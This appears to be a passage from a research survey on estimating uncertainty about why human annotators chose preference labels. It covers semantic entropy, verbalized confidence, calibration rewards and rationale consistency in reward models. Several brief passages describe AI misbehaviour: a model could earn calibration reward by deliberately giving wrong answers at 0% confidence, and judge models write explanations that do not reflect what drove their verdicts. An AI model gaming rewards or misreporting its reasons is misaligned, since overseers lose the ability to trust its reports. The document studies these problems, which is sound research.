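A more lenient rule has the opposite fault of grouping different reasons together. *VISTA* (2026), a method for auditing models that read both images and text, instructs the judging model to ignore differences in "wording or detail level" and check whether one response's core claim covers the other's. It links every pair that passes in both directions and treats all connected responses as one group. Suppose one of the ten explanations reads "A is accurate and detailed". A lenient judge might match it with "A has fewer errors" because both are about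 accuracy, and with "A is longer" because both are about how much A contains. All three explanations would then be in one group, even if the judge never matched "A has fewer errors" with "A is longer" directly.

Sameness of meaning should be *transitive*, so if X means the same as Y, and Y means the same as Z, then X means the same as Z. Kuhn and colleagues rely on this to save time, comparing each new answer with just one member of each existing group. Partial overlap between reasons is not transitive, so the groups can depend on which explanation the model wrote first.

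People who compare explanations by hand use a looser standard. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), a study of how people judge whether a text or an image supports a statement, counts two explanations as the same when they "rely on the same underlying consideration". In one case, an annotator labelled a statement about a girl as contradicted by a text and also by an image, but for different reasons. The explanation for the text was that the girl was playing rather than learning a new program, and the explanation for the image was that her parents were not in it. The standard sensibly treats these as different explanations, but it leaves open whether accuracy and good sourcing are one consideration or two.

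For preference labels, one could group reasons by what they predict, using Skalse and colleagues' test of whether an ambiguity matters for the intended use. A language model could predict the label on a fixed set of new pairs under each reason, and reasons with matching predictions would share a group. "A has fewer errors" and "A cites its sources" would belong together if developers only cared about pairs with genuine citations, but would need separate groups if some pairs contained invented citations. The entropy would still depend on which pairs the developers included, though they could inspect and defend that choice.

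### Grouping by distance

Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, divide these methods into a comparison, which scores how alike two outputs are, and a summary, which combines all the scores into one number. Researchers have mostly worked on the summary and used models built for other tasks to make the comparison. Hoche and colleagues show that these borrowed models can fail badly. An entailment model gave an average similarity of only 0.29 to pairs of correct answers that differed greatly in length, while a general-purpose sentence embedding gave 0.91 to pairs in which one answer contradicted the other but shared most of its words.

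Both faults matter when the texts being compared are reasons. The entailment model would tend to separate short and long versions of the same reason. The embedding might merge "chosen because it was accurate" with "chosen because it looked accurate", which would hide the difference between an annotator who checked a citation and one who believed an invented one.

Hoche and colleagues trained an embedding model to compare answers. They sampled many answers to each question, had a language model mark them as correct or incorrect, and taught the embedding model to place correct answers close together and incorrect ones further away. Using this model improved existing uncertainty methods in 120 of 126 tests. They measured success by *AUROC*, the ranking measure Becker and Soatto used, on which guessing scores 0.5. The best version averaged 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the best method using a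 comparison not trained for this purpose.

The training works because all correct answers to a factual question can be assumed to mean the same thing. Nobody can mark proposed reasons as correct when the annotator's reason is unknown. Even if somebody could, the annotator might have had two quite different reasons, and the training would push them together.

*Embedding Semantic Entropy* (Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues, November 2026) proposes dropping entailment altogether. The method converts each answer, together with its question, into an embedding and clusters the embeddings. Each cluster forms around one real answer, called its *medoid*, which a person can read as the cluster's representative. The method tries different numbers of clusters, rejects any arrangement with a cluster that is too spread out, and stops adding clusters when they no longer improve the separation much.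 It then calculates entropy over the clusters as before. It had the best or joint-best AUROC in 15 of 20 combinations of models and question sets.

A readable medoid would be useful for clusters of reasons, since a developer could see at once that one cluster was about sources and another about length. But Raveendran and colleagues designed the method for short factual answers, and its rule of starting with two clusters unless the embeddings are practically identical suits only those. Ten samples of "London" pass that test. If a model was certain that the reason was accuracy but phrased it ten ways, the method would produce at least two clusters and an entropy above zero.

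Researchers also have to choose the limit on how spread out a cluster may be. Raveendran and colleagues chose it separately for each combination, by finding the value that best predicted wrong answers. The average choice ranged from 0.11 for one model to 0.23 for another, so a limit tuned on one model may not suit the next. When the clusters contain reasons, there are no known errors to tune the limit on. It could be tuned on human groupings instead, but automatic methods do not reproduce those perfectly. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), two entailment-based groupings and an embedding-based one scored between 0.60 and 0.89 on measures of agreement with a human rater, where 1 is perfect.

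### Comparing the structure of explanations

The two kinds of lawyer who prefer longer memos would explain themselves in much the same vocabulary, so an embedding might well group their explanations together. But only one kind prefers longer memos because they associate length with thoroughness.

*Understanding the Uncertainty of LLM Explanations* (Da, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that could in principle detect this. A language model lists the sub-questions it needs to settle before answering, answers each one, and then connects the results into a graph called a *reasoning topology*. The points of the graph are intermediate answers, and the links are the sub-questions leading from one to the next. Repeating the process gives several graphs for the same question.

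Da and colleagues measure the distance between two graphs as the smallest total weight of edits that turns one into the other. Replacing a point or a link adds little to the distance if the old and new texts have similar embeddings. Deleting one adds little if it resembles the rest of its graph. The uncertainty score is the variance of these distances over all pairs of graphs.

Variance is an odd choice here because the distances between ten explanations would have zero variance both if the explanations were identical and if they were all different and equally far apart. Two groups of five, with identical explanations within each group, would score much higher than ten unrelated explanations. The average distance would avoid this problem.

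Da and colleagues tested the score by making each model answer early, which measured how much it relied on its full reasoning. A good uncertainty score should fall as this reliance rises, so they hoped for negative correlations. On maths word problems, the correlation was −0.43 for Llama 3.3 70B and −0.35 for GPT-4o mini, but +0.12 for Phi-4. On yes-or-no questions, it ranged from −0.29 to 0.01 across five models. This is modest evidence that the score reflects something about how a model reaches its own answers, but it isn't evidence about human reasons, because a model can rely fully on a wrong explanation of someone else's choice.

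A newer method, *GUT* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), builds one graph from all the samples. It splits each chain of reasoning into steps and merges steps that entail each other, so that chains share points where they agree and branch where they differ. It then combines the shape of the graph with the model's uncertainty about the words in each step. On three sets of maths problems with Qwen3-4B, the best version of the method had AUROCs between 0.80 and 0.89, compared with 0.53 to 0.56 for semantic entropy and 0.53 to 0.65 for reasoning topology.

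Liang and colleagues also trained models to reduce their uncertainty, using a simpler measure that correlates weakly with the graph score. On one set of problems, this lowered Qwen3-4B's graph uncertainty by 20% and raised its accuracy from 53.8% to 57.0%. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised accuracy more, to 61.0%, but left the uncertainty unchanged, so a model can apparently become more accurate without reasoning more uniformly. If a model were trained this way to explain labels, we would have no accuracy figure to check whether lower uncertainty meant better explanations. Training could reduce the model's entropy over reasons to zero just by teaching it to give length as the reason every time.

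### Entropy within an explanation

So far, each sample has been a whole reason. Researchers also measure entropy while a model is still writing, and the results are easy to confuse with uncertainty over reasons.

*Token entropy* is the model's uncertainty about the next word or part of a word. *InfoDensity* (2026) defines *step entropy* as the average token entropy over one step of reasoning, and so do Gwak, Son and Kim (2025), in *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning*:

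step entropy = Σ (token entropy) / number of tokens in the step.

Averaging uncertainty over tokens can hide uncertainty about the word that states the reason. For example, two models might each explain a label in a 30-token sentence. The first always gives accuracy as the reason, but at ten places in the sentence two synonyms are equally likely. In the second model's sentence, only one word is uncertain, and it is equally likely to be "accuracy" or "length".

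| Measure | Sure of the reason, unsure of the wording | Unsure of the reason, sure of the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Step entropy | 0.33 bits | 0.03 bits |
| Entropy over whole reasons | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The model with no doubt about the annotator has ten times the step entropy of the one that is completely undecided.

The example is artificial, but real token entropy behaves somewhat like this. *ARES* (2025) reports that brief uncertainty about punctuation and function words often dominates it, and recommends averaging over windows of four to eight tokens to reduce the noise. Entropy is also high where a model decides what to do next. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) found high values on words such as "first", "recall" and "thus", and in sentences where the model starts to check its work. These values are signs of a search for an answer. If they occur while a model checks whether B contains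 an error, they may reflect difficulty with the text of B rather than uncertainty about the person who read it.

Step entropy can still indicate whether a solution is correct. Gwak and colleagues found that on average it declined smoothly in correct solutions to competition maths problems and stayed noisy in incorrect ones. Choosing among five solutions by how smoothly step entropy changed raised one model's accuracy from 40% to 53% on one set of problems. In single solutions, however, they found the entropy peaks hard to interpret from the text, and words like "but" and "wait" could be more common in correct solutions than in incorrect ones.

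Another approach measures a model's uncertainty about its final answer instead of its words. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) stops a model after each step, samples five final answers from that point, and calculates their entropy. A steady decline in entropy predicted a correct answer better than low entropy at the last step. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found that a model explores with high entropy and then abruptly settles on an answer.

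When the label is already known, sampling final labels after each step would give zero entropy throughout, so one would have to sample reasons instead. In the running example, the entropy before the model writes anything is 1.49 bits. If its explanation happens to open with "The annotator checked the facts", nearly every continuation will be about accuracy, and the entropy will drop almost to zero. The entropy would drop just as far if the explanation opened with "The annotator was impressed by the amount of detail", but the continuations would then favor a different reason.

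Some drops in entropy are justified. For example, the reasoning may identify an invented citation in A, which makes careful fact-checking a less likely explanation for the label. But that citation was in the text from the start, and no new information about the annotator arrives during the reasoning. To tell whether a drop reflects such a finding or only a commitment to one reason, one would restart the explanation several times and see whether it settles on the same reason. This again measures entropy over whole reasons.

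### The charge that this is only clustering

Chen, Da and colleagues argue in *Position* (May 2026) that most uncertainty measures for language models are "just unsupervised clustering algorithms". Semantic entropy groups outputs explicitly, while graph-based measures do so implicitly by estimating how many clusters the responses form. Chen and colleagues also include methods that ask a model whether its answer is true, arguing that these test whether the answer lies in a high-confidence region of the model's internal states. That is a stretch, as they partly concede, because these methods don't compare outputs with each other. They exempt ensembles, plain token entropy, and classifiers trained on known right and wrong answers.

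The objection to semantic entropy is that clustering can measure how tightly points group together but not whether the groups correspond to anything real. A model that gives the same false answer every time gets an entropy of zero. The results also change with the number of samples, the temperature and the threshold for calling two outputs equivalent, and no outside standard determines the right settings.

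As evidence, Chen and colleagues ran three methods on the same science questions with the model Qwen2.5-32B and compared the lists of questions each method rated most uncertain. They measured the overlap between two lists with the *Jaccard index*, the number of questions on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The last row of the table gives the expected overlap between two random lists of the same size.

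| Methods compared | Most uncertain 10% | Most uncertain 20% | Most uncertain 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy and graph-based | 0.134 | 0.166 | 0.266 |
| Semantic entropy and asking the model | 0.080 | 0.159 | 0.229 |
| Graph-based and asking the model | 0.224 | 0.319 | 0.404 |
| Two random lists | 0.053 | 0.111 | 0.176 |

An index of 0.08 means that the two lists share about 15% of their entries, compared with 10% by chance. Even the best match in the first column, 0.224, means they share only about 37%. A developer who sent the most uncertain tenth of cases to a human expert would therefore send mostly different cases depending on which method they used.

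These figures come from one model and one set of questions. They show that the methods can't all be good measures of the same thing, though one of them might be. They also cast some doubt on the claim that the methods are essentially the same, because equivalent methods should agree more often. The table is better evidence that the choice of method matters a great deal than that every method fails.

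### When consistency is informative

Consistency may often predict correctness even if, as Chen and colleagues argue, easy cases inflate the averages and the method fails on confident errors, where people most need a warning. In tests by Pishehvar and colleagues, semantic entropy identified a small model's mistakes on school maths problems with an AUROC of 0.871. That would be very useful in practice, even if it missed the mistakes that the model repeats every time.

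Pishehvar and colleagues also found that semantic entropy got a misleadingly good score on artificial arithmetic problems, because it was tracking how hard each question looked. A rule based only on the number of digits and operations did just as well without running a model.

Entropy over reasons could mislead in a similar way. A model has four possible reasons to mention when two responses differ in accuracy, length, tone and formatting, but only one when they differ just in tone. The entropy would then mostly reflect the number of visible differences, regardless of how the annotator decided. Counting the differences directly would be a simple control, but without ground-truth reasons, nobody could tell whether the entropy measured the annotator's reasons better than the count did.

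Consistency across sampled answers is informative about facts largely because a question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones. A model that has learned the right answer gives it repeatedly, while one that hasn't tends to give varied answers. Explanations of a label can also be consistent because some explanations are more natural to write. For example, accuracy is a respectable reason for preferring a response, so a model may repeatedly propose it for annotators who never checked a fact.

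Language models can also write a convincing case for a label no person gave. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) studied models that judge pairs of responses and explain their verdicts. When the verdict disagreed with the human label, an entailment model could still recover the verdict from 65.8% of the explanations. Human explanations pointed to the human's own label 82.7% of the time. An explanation that fits its label well is therefore weak evidence that anybody chose the label for that reason.

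A perfectly informed model would have zero entropy on a factual question, so lower entropy is usually better there. When the question is why a person gave a label, the right entropy may be well above zero. In the running example, the posterior after one label has an entropy of 1.37 bits, with 55% on accuracy. Under the example's assumptions, a model that named accuracy in all ten samples would be overconfident. A model with an entropy of 1.37 bits could still be wrong, for example if it put the 55% on length.

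A spread of proposed reasons does help developers decide what to test. If a model proposes both accuracy and length, developers can look for a pair on which the two reasons predict different labels. Length may still be the reason when the model proposes only accuracy, but then the output doesn't point developers to it.

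## Asking the model how confident it is in a reason

We can ask a model directly how confident it is in a reason, instead of inferring this from counts of sampled explanations. *Verbalized confidence* is a probability that the model writes as part of its reply. Getting it takes only one reply and no access to the model's internals, but what the number means depends partly on the question.

### Three ways to ask

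A researcher can ask the model about one reason, with a question such as "How likely is it that the annotator chose A mainly because it was more accurate?" The researcher can also list accuracy, length and careless clicking as possible main reasons and ask the model to divide 100% among them. The list can include "another reason" in case the main reason isn't one of those three.

Because the questions include the word "mainly", only one reason can be true, so a model's answers to separate questions about different reasons must not total more than 100%. Without that word, the model could sensibly answer 70% for accuracy and 60% for length, because an annotator can care about both. The probabilities that accuracy was the main reason and that it was not must also add up to exactly 100%.

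Models often break these rules. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports that Qwen3.8-27B violated the negation rule by 0.122 when it stated its probabilities and by 0.293 when the researchers read them from its first output token. Jev, a model that outputs probabilities directly, violated the rule by only 0.064. But Jev's separate probabilities for three exclusive options added up to 0.14 more than 1, and its yes-or-no probabilities differed from those it gave when choosing among options. Asking about accuracy alone may therefore give a different probability from asking about the whole list.

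Asking for the whole list at once mostly hides the problem, since a model can easily write three numbers that add up to 100. Changing something that should make no difference, such as the order of the list or the wording of an entry, reveals more. If accuracy gets 55% at the top of the list and 40% at the bottom, some of that confidence came from its position. Asking the same question several times also helps. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) found that repeated answers varied most for probabilities in the middle of the range, where the probabilities from a model undecided between accuracy and length would fall.

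A stronger check combines the answers to several questions. In the running example, the priors of 50%, 30% and 20% and the chances of choosing A under each reason imply an 82% forecast for the label. If the model forecasts 70% when asked directly, at least one of its seven numbers is wrong. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven frontier models on this rule, the law of total probability, and found that their coherence varied about 4.5-fold. Persistent violations were a sign of inaccurate answers, so they could help developers decide which answers to distrust. Passing is less informative. The two models that disagreed about whether the code reviewer minded vulnerabilities would both pass, because each one's probabilities imply its 90% forecast.

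We can check the probability a model gives to unlisted reasons by removing a listed one. Suppose a model gives 50% to accuracy, 30% to length, 10% to careless clicking and 10% to "something else". If we delete length from the list, "something else" should rise to 40% and the other two should stay the same. A model that instead gives 75% to accuracy, 15% to careless clicking and 10% to "something else" has divided length's 30% between the two reasons still listed.

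### High confidence in nearly every explanation

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models* (Tanneru, Agarwal and Lakkaraju, 2023) was among the first papers to ask models how confident they were in their explanations. The researchers gave OpenAI models maths problems and commonsense questions. In one prompt, they told the model to score the importance of each word in the question and then state its confidence in the scores. In another, they asked for step-by-step reasoning with a confidence for each step. The stated confidence averaged 94.46% across both kinds of explanation and five sets of questions.

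Tanneru and colleagues call this overconfidence. They are probably right, but they observed only that the numbers hardly varied. They had no correct importance scores for comparison, so they could not tell how many explanations warranted 94% confidence. Some of the confidence was justified, since in one sample reply the model gives 100% to a step that only repeats a sentence from the problem.

Tanneru and colleagues also tried measuring confidence by how consistent a model's explanations were across ten paraphrases of a question, or across five samples for the same wording. More consistent explanations tended to be more *faithful*, meaning that they reflected what drove the model's answer, although this trend rests on averages for just five sets of questions. The researchers also report that explanations of correct answers were more consistent, but their significance tests showed a clear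 difference in only four of twenty comparisons, all of them with InstructGPT on maths problems.

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) later found the same crowding near the top of the scale for confidence in answers. Small models asked for a percentage reported near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong. A larger model does not necessarily do better. In the dice test, the judge's stated confidence was highest for the dice it had the least information about.

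A model's stated confidence may be unreliable partly because it does not reflect the information the model carries internally. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models carry well-calibrated information about their accuracy, but the direction in their internal activity that encodes it is almost unrelated to the direction that controls stated confidence. Steering the stated number to match the internal estimate improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. This is encouraging for factual questions, but it is unknown whether models carry a comparable signal about another person's reasons. Finding one would require examples in which the reason is known.

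Li and Huai (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models for Question Answering*, start from medical questions in which people have marked the words essential to an explanation. The model scores every word, and the method picks the cut-off score that would have captured enough of the marked words. If new questions resemble the old ones, the selected words will include at least a chosen fraction of the essential ones on average, however poor the model's scores are. In one test the guaranteed fraction was 55%, and reaching it took about three words per question. The guarantee comes entirely from the human marks, so it covers only agreement with what people marked.

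### Paying a model to be calibrated

Developers can also train models to state better numbers. Ordinary reinforcement learning on questions with known answers pays 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as knowledge. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), which subtracts a Brier penalty:

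reward = z − (q − z)²,

where z is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence. At 90% confidence, a correct answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81. A wrong answer at 10% loses only 0.01.

If an answer has probability p of being correct, the expected reward works out to

p² − (q − p)².

The penalty disappears when q equals p, so the model gains nothing by exaggerating. The remaining expected reward, p², is largest for the answer most likely to be right. Otherwise, a model could collect an easy reward for calibration by deliberately giving wrong answers and stating 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues show that the log score, although proper, does not prevent this, because its penalty has no upper limit. Under that score, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, given at 50% confidence, has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately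 wrong answer at 0% confidence earns 0.

Researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the paragraphs to create uncertainty.

| Training | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error on HotpotQA | Calibration error on six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
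| Ordinary rewards | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Training on maths problems instead gave a calibration error of 0.26 with ordinary rewards and 0.10 with RLCR. RLCR also has the model write an analysis of its uncertainty before stating a number, but most of the improvement came from the reward. The RLCR model's error on HotpotQA was 0.09 even without the analysis, while adding the analysis to the ordinary model only reduced its error to 0.34.

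In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) give a reward of 2q − q² for a correct answer and −q² for a wrong one, where q is the model's stated confidence. This is the RLCR reward written out case by case. In their tests, calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and accuracy rose slightly. *CALIBER* (2026) trains the model to state how confident it is that it can solve the question before it starts reasoning, and how confident it is in its answer afterwards.

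*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports a weakness in this kind of training. A model learns only from the confidence numbers it writes, and before training, three models in the study wrote a number below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses. A model that nearly always writes 95% gets almost no feedback on how 30% would have been rewarded. RLCR can then correct the model's average confidence without teaching it to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. On one set of maths problems, an RLCR model's accuracy was 39.1% lower than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

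To fix this, Wang and colleagues add a round of training before the reinforcement learning. They sample 50 answers to each question and give every answer a target halfway between the question's success rate and the answer's own correctness (1 or 0). If 30 of the 50 are right, the right answers get a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3. They then balance the examples so that each target appears equally often. Adding this round lowered RLCR's calibration error from 0.145 to 0.086 on maths and from 0.312 to 0.182 on general questions. They also compared ways of writing the confidence level. Percentages gave the lowest calibration error on maths, but whole numbers from 0 to 9 did best on general questions. The words "low", "medium" and "high" were worst at ranking right answers above wrong ones on both kinds of question.

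*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) is the extension closest to the problem of reasons. It trains a model to list several candidate answers with a confidence for each, and the penalty is the average squared error over the list. This worked very well on medical diagnoses, with a calibration error of 0.02 for whether the list contained a correct diagnosis. On HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs, the right answer was among the three candidates less than 30% of the time, so the three confidences should usually have added up to much less than 1. They still tended to add up to 1, and the calibration error for the whole list was 0.44. The format allowed a lower total and the reward penalised the excess, but training did not overcome the model's tendency to divide all its confidence among the answers it had listed.

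A model asked for three reasons may assign all its probability to them and leave none for a reason it has not thought of. Adding an entry for unlisted reasons lets the model assign probability to them, but the deletion check is still needed to see whether the model uses the entry properly.

### No answer key for reasons

RLCR and the follow-ups described above depend on z. For a factual question, a program sets z by comparing the model's answer with the known one. For a reason, z would have to be 1 when the proposed reason was the annotator's actual reason, but there is normally no record of the actual reason.

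If z records anything other than whether the reason is the real one, the model learns something different. If z records whether the model predicted the label correctly, the reward trains label uncertainty, and opposite views of the code reviewer get the same reward. If z records whether the model named the annotator's stated reason, the reward trains predictions of what annotators say about themselves. Using another language model as the checker is cheap, but it can make the model overconfident. Suppose accuracy is the real reason for 55% of a set of labels, but the checker accepts it for 95% because it is plausible. Training would push the stated confidence in accuracy towards 95%. The calibration error measured against the checker would be close to zero, while the confidence would be 40 points too high.

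Calibration learned on facts might transfer to reasons, but RLCR's results don't show that it does. RLCR roughly halved the untrained model's calibration error on the six other sets, from 0.40 to 0.21, but that is still seven times its error on HotpotQA. Those sets also consisted of questions with answer keys, so they did not test calibration about reasons.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) train a model's stated confidence to match how consistently it gives the same answer when sampled repeatedly. They call this *faithful calibration* and distinguish it from matching confidence to how often the answers are correct. This target needs no answer key, though their full reward also includes accuracy to stop the answers getting worse. If the method were applied to reasons, a model that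 named accuracy as the reason for a label in seven samples out of ten would state 70% confidence in that reason. Developers could then learn from one reply, instead of ten, how much the proposed reasons vary. However, a model that named accuracy every time would learn to state 100%, even if that reason were wrong.

### Matching the spread of human labels

Disagreement among annotators is observable, so it can serve as a training target. Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, use it for judgments of sarcasm, sentiment and offensiveness, with three to six annotators per text. Their model gives a label, a rationale and a confidence between 50% and 100%. With two possible labels, the reward for confidence amounts to

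1 − |model's probability for a label − share of annotators who chose it|.

If four of five annotators call a post offensive, the model gets the highest reward for stating 80% confidence. With the 8-billion-parameter Qwen-3, the average gap on sarcasm was 0.216 after ordinary training on majority labels and 0.146 with the full method. Adding rationales and confidence to the training examples produced most of the improvement, reducing the gap to 0.158 without the reward.

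The absolute gap is flawed even as a measure of label uncertainty, because it is not a proper score. Suppose 90% of people would find a post offensive, and five people chosen at random label it. All five will call it offensive 59% of the time, so a model scores best on average by stating 100%. Squaring the gap would make 90% the best answer.

Even if the model's stated confidence matched the labels perfectly, it would not show why the annotators chose them. If four of five annotators call a post offensive, all four may object to a slur, or two may object to the slur and two to a stereotype. The model gets the same reward for stating 80% for "offensive" whichever explanation it rates as more likely.

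The rationales do not fill this gap, because the datasets contain no explanations from the annotators. Lu and colleagues instead had GPT-4o write reference rationales from the majority label and the spread of labels, and checked a sample by hand. A smaller model then rewards the trained model for producing similar rationales. Two people rated the trained model's rationales 3.99 out of 5 for how well they reflected uncertainty, up from 2.85 for the original model. The model got better at discussing ambiguity, but the raters did not know why the annotators had chosen their labels, so their scores cannot show whether the rationales identified the annotators' reasons.

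### The model's verdict and the human's reason

A model's explanation of why it prefers response A is a claim about the model, so researchers can test it by changing the model's input or cutting its reasoning short, as Tanneru and colleagues did. These tests can't show why an annotator preferred A, because that depends on the annotator. The two kinds of explanation are easy to confuse in a *generative reward model*, which writes out reasons before its verdict. Because the model learns to match human labels, readers can mistake its reasons for the annotators' reasons, even if it reaches the same labels in a different way.

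Models' explanations of their own verdicts have problems too. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had five language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters compare pairs of summaries. In most tests, one model had written both summaries as paraphrases with the same content. The researchers then labeled each summary with its supposed source, sometimes correctly and sometimes swapped, or added a meaningless badge. A judge that relied on the text should give the same verdict and explanation every time.

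Even when the verdict stayed the same, the explanations changed by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. These figures are hard to accept as stated because, under the formula given, the embeddings of the two explanations would have to point in largely opposite directions, which is unusual for two texts about the same summaries. The change also did not always follow the label. The wording leaned towards the label in about 43% of Mistral-7B's explanations and 25% to 35% of Llama-3.1-8B's, but in at most 10% for the other three judges.

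The clearer evidence comes from padding one summary with redundant text. With a simple prompt, 30% to 55% of the explanations then reflected the padding, for example by treating length as detail. Telling the judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding raised the share to between 48% and 70%, perhaps because they could use the criteria to make the same preference sound more respectable. The share fell to between 15% and 26% when the judges first had to write notes with quotations, and could score and rank the summaries only after those notes were locked.

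The same procedure made verdicts more stable. After the researchers corrected swapped labels, judges changed their verdicts 76% to 85% of the time with the simple prompt and 5% to 22% of the time with the notes. Some of this stability may come from the judges declaring many more ties. Tapwal and colleagues also tested only summaries and report neither confidence intervals nor repeated runs, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the direction of the effect.

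They did not ask the judges about human choices, but the same problem could arise there. A judge that mistakes padding for useful detail may report with high confidence that an annotator who chose the padded response valued detail, even if the annotator clicked without reading. Adding a badge that the annotator never saw could expose this error. The badge cannot have influenced the annotator's choice, so any change it causes in the model's probabilities over the annotator's reasons must come from the model.

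Asking the model for likelihoods before it sees the label could also help with inferring people's reasons. The model would read both responses and estimate, for each possible reason, how likely an annotator with that reason would be to choose A. Once the label was revealed, ordinary code could use Bayes' rule to update the probability of each reason. The model could still misjudge how people behave, but it couldn't adjust its estimates to fit the label.

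## Whether annotators' own reasons can serve as the standard

The obvious way to get reference answers for why annotators chose their labels is to ask them. They know things that no text records, such as whether they opened a cited source. In *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023) asked people to explain their own labels for pairs of sentences, and six of the explanations showed that the annotator had misread the text. A method that uses only the question and the answers would miss a reason like that.

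Having to explain a label may also make annotators read more carefully, since someone who would have clicked carelessly now has to give a reason. That is good for the labels, but it means that a label with an explanation may not have the same causes as one without.

### Scoring a model against written reasons

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measure what they call *rationale consistency*, the share of human reasons that a model recovers when it judges the same pair of responses. Most of them work on Alibaba's Qwen models. Their data comes from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which experts compared responses and wrote comments. GPT-5 splits the comments on each pair into "atomic" points, each making one specific criticism. The model under test lists five reasons for its own verdict, and another language model scores how well each reason matches each human point,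 from 0 to 1. A reason can match only one point, so a vague remark such as "B is better written" can't earn credit several times over. Using the matching with the highest total,

rationale consistency = average over all pairs of (total matching score / number of human points).

If the annotators made four points, and a model fully matches one and half matches another, it scores 1.5/4, or 0.375, on that pair.

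Wang and colleagues tested 19 models on 1,000 pairs, and the best scored only about 0.4 on rationale consistency. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini predicted the labels about equally well, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. In one example, a user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. Both models correctly picked response B. Among o3's reasons were that response A exceeded the limit and omitted the product's name, while o3-mini's included B's emoji and its heading, which promised "Under 100 Characters". Three of the four human reasons appeared in o3's rationale, and none appeared in o3-mini's.

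In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) use an all-or-nothing test in which Gemini-3-Pro decides whether a reward model's explanation contains the decisive points of a reference explanation. *Spurious correctness* is the share of correct verdicts whose explanations fail this test. On HelpSteer3, the reward model RRM-32B and the general model Qwen3-14B had nearly the same label accuracy (74.7% and 74.1%), but spurious correctness was 59.0% for RRM-32B and 40.0% for Qwen3-14B. Lai and colleagues then used each model to train a copy of the same chatbot. The copy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse.

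Across the reward models they compared in this way, the later performance of the chatbots correlated at 0.947 with the share of verdicts that had both the right label and a matching explanation, but at only 0.366 with label accuracy alone. They compared only a handful of reward models, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap is large.

In *RIGHTDIFF*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) train a reward model to list the differences between two responses, pick out the ones that matter, turn those into criteria, and then judge the responses. Like the other two groups, they found that rewarding a model only for correct labels makes its explanations worse.

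| Measure on HelpSteer3 | Before reinforcement learning | Rewarded for labels only | Rewarded for labels and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human points recovered (Wang and colleagues) | 25% | 21% | 37% |
| Correct verdicts with a matching explanation (Lai and colleagues, Qwen3-14B) | 60% | 53% | 71% |
| Reference points recovered (Chen and colleagues) | 68% | 54% | 80% |

A developer who watched only label accuracy would have missed the decline, because accuracy rose under the label-only reward, from 74.1% to 75.5% in the second row and from 74.5% to 75.1% in the third. Wang and colleagues found that the same kind of training increased from 18% to 62% the share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other. Rewarding only the reasons also failed in their experiments, because the model gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning.

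The improvement from rewarding both barely carried over to new material. On creative writing judged by a different group of annotators, Wang and colleagues' model recovered 25% of the human points, up from 24% before training. The model seems to have learned mostly what HelpSteer3's annotators tend to mention.

### What goes into the answer key

None of these answer keys is simply a record of what annotators said. Wang and colleagues told GPT-5 to keep remarks about specific problems with the responses and drop vague or subjective ones. In one pair, about a claim that Margaret Thatcher had hypnotised a minister, an annotator wrote that the second response was better because it was "less subjective". GPT-5 discarded the remark as a subjective evaluation, although it was the annotator's explicit reason for the label.

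Some of the remaining points are not reasons for the label. In the advertising example, one of the four human points is that B, the preferred response, left out the idea of playing in advance. That counts against the label, yet a model gets credit for identifying it. Rationale consistency therefore measures whether a model identifies the flaws that people identified, which is useful but doesn't show which flaw determined the label.

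Chen and colleagues treat length and decorative formatting as immaterial unless the user asked for them. That makes sense for training a good judge, but it means their answer key excludes length as a reason even when an annotator chose an answer because it was longer. A language model, Qwen3.7-Max, also wrote the reference reasons for their test on HelpSteer3.

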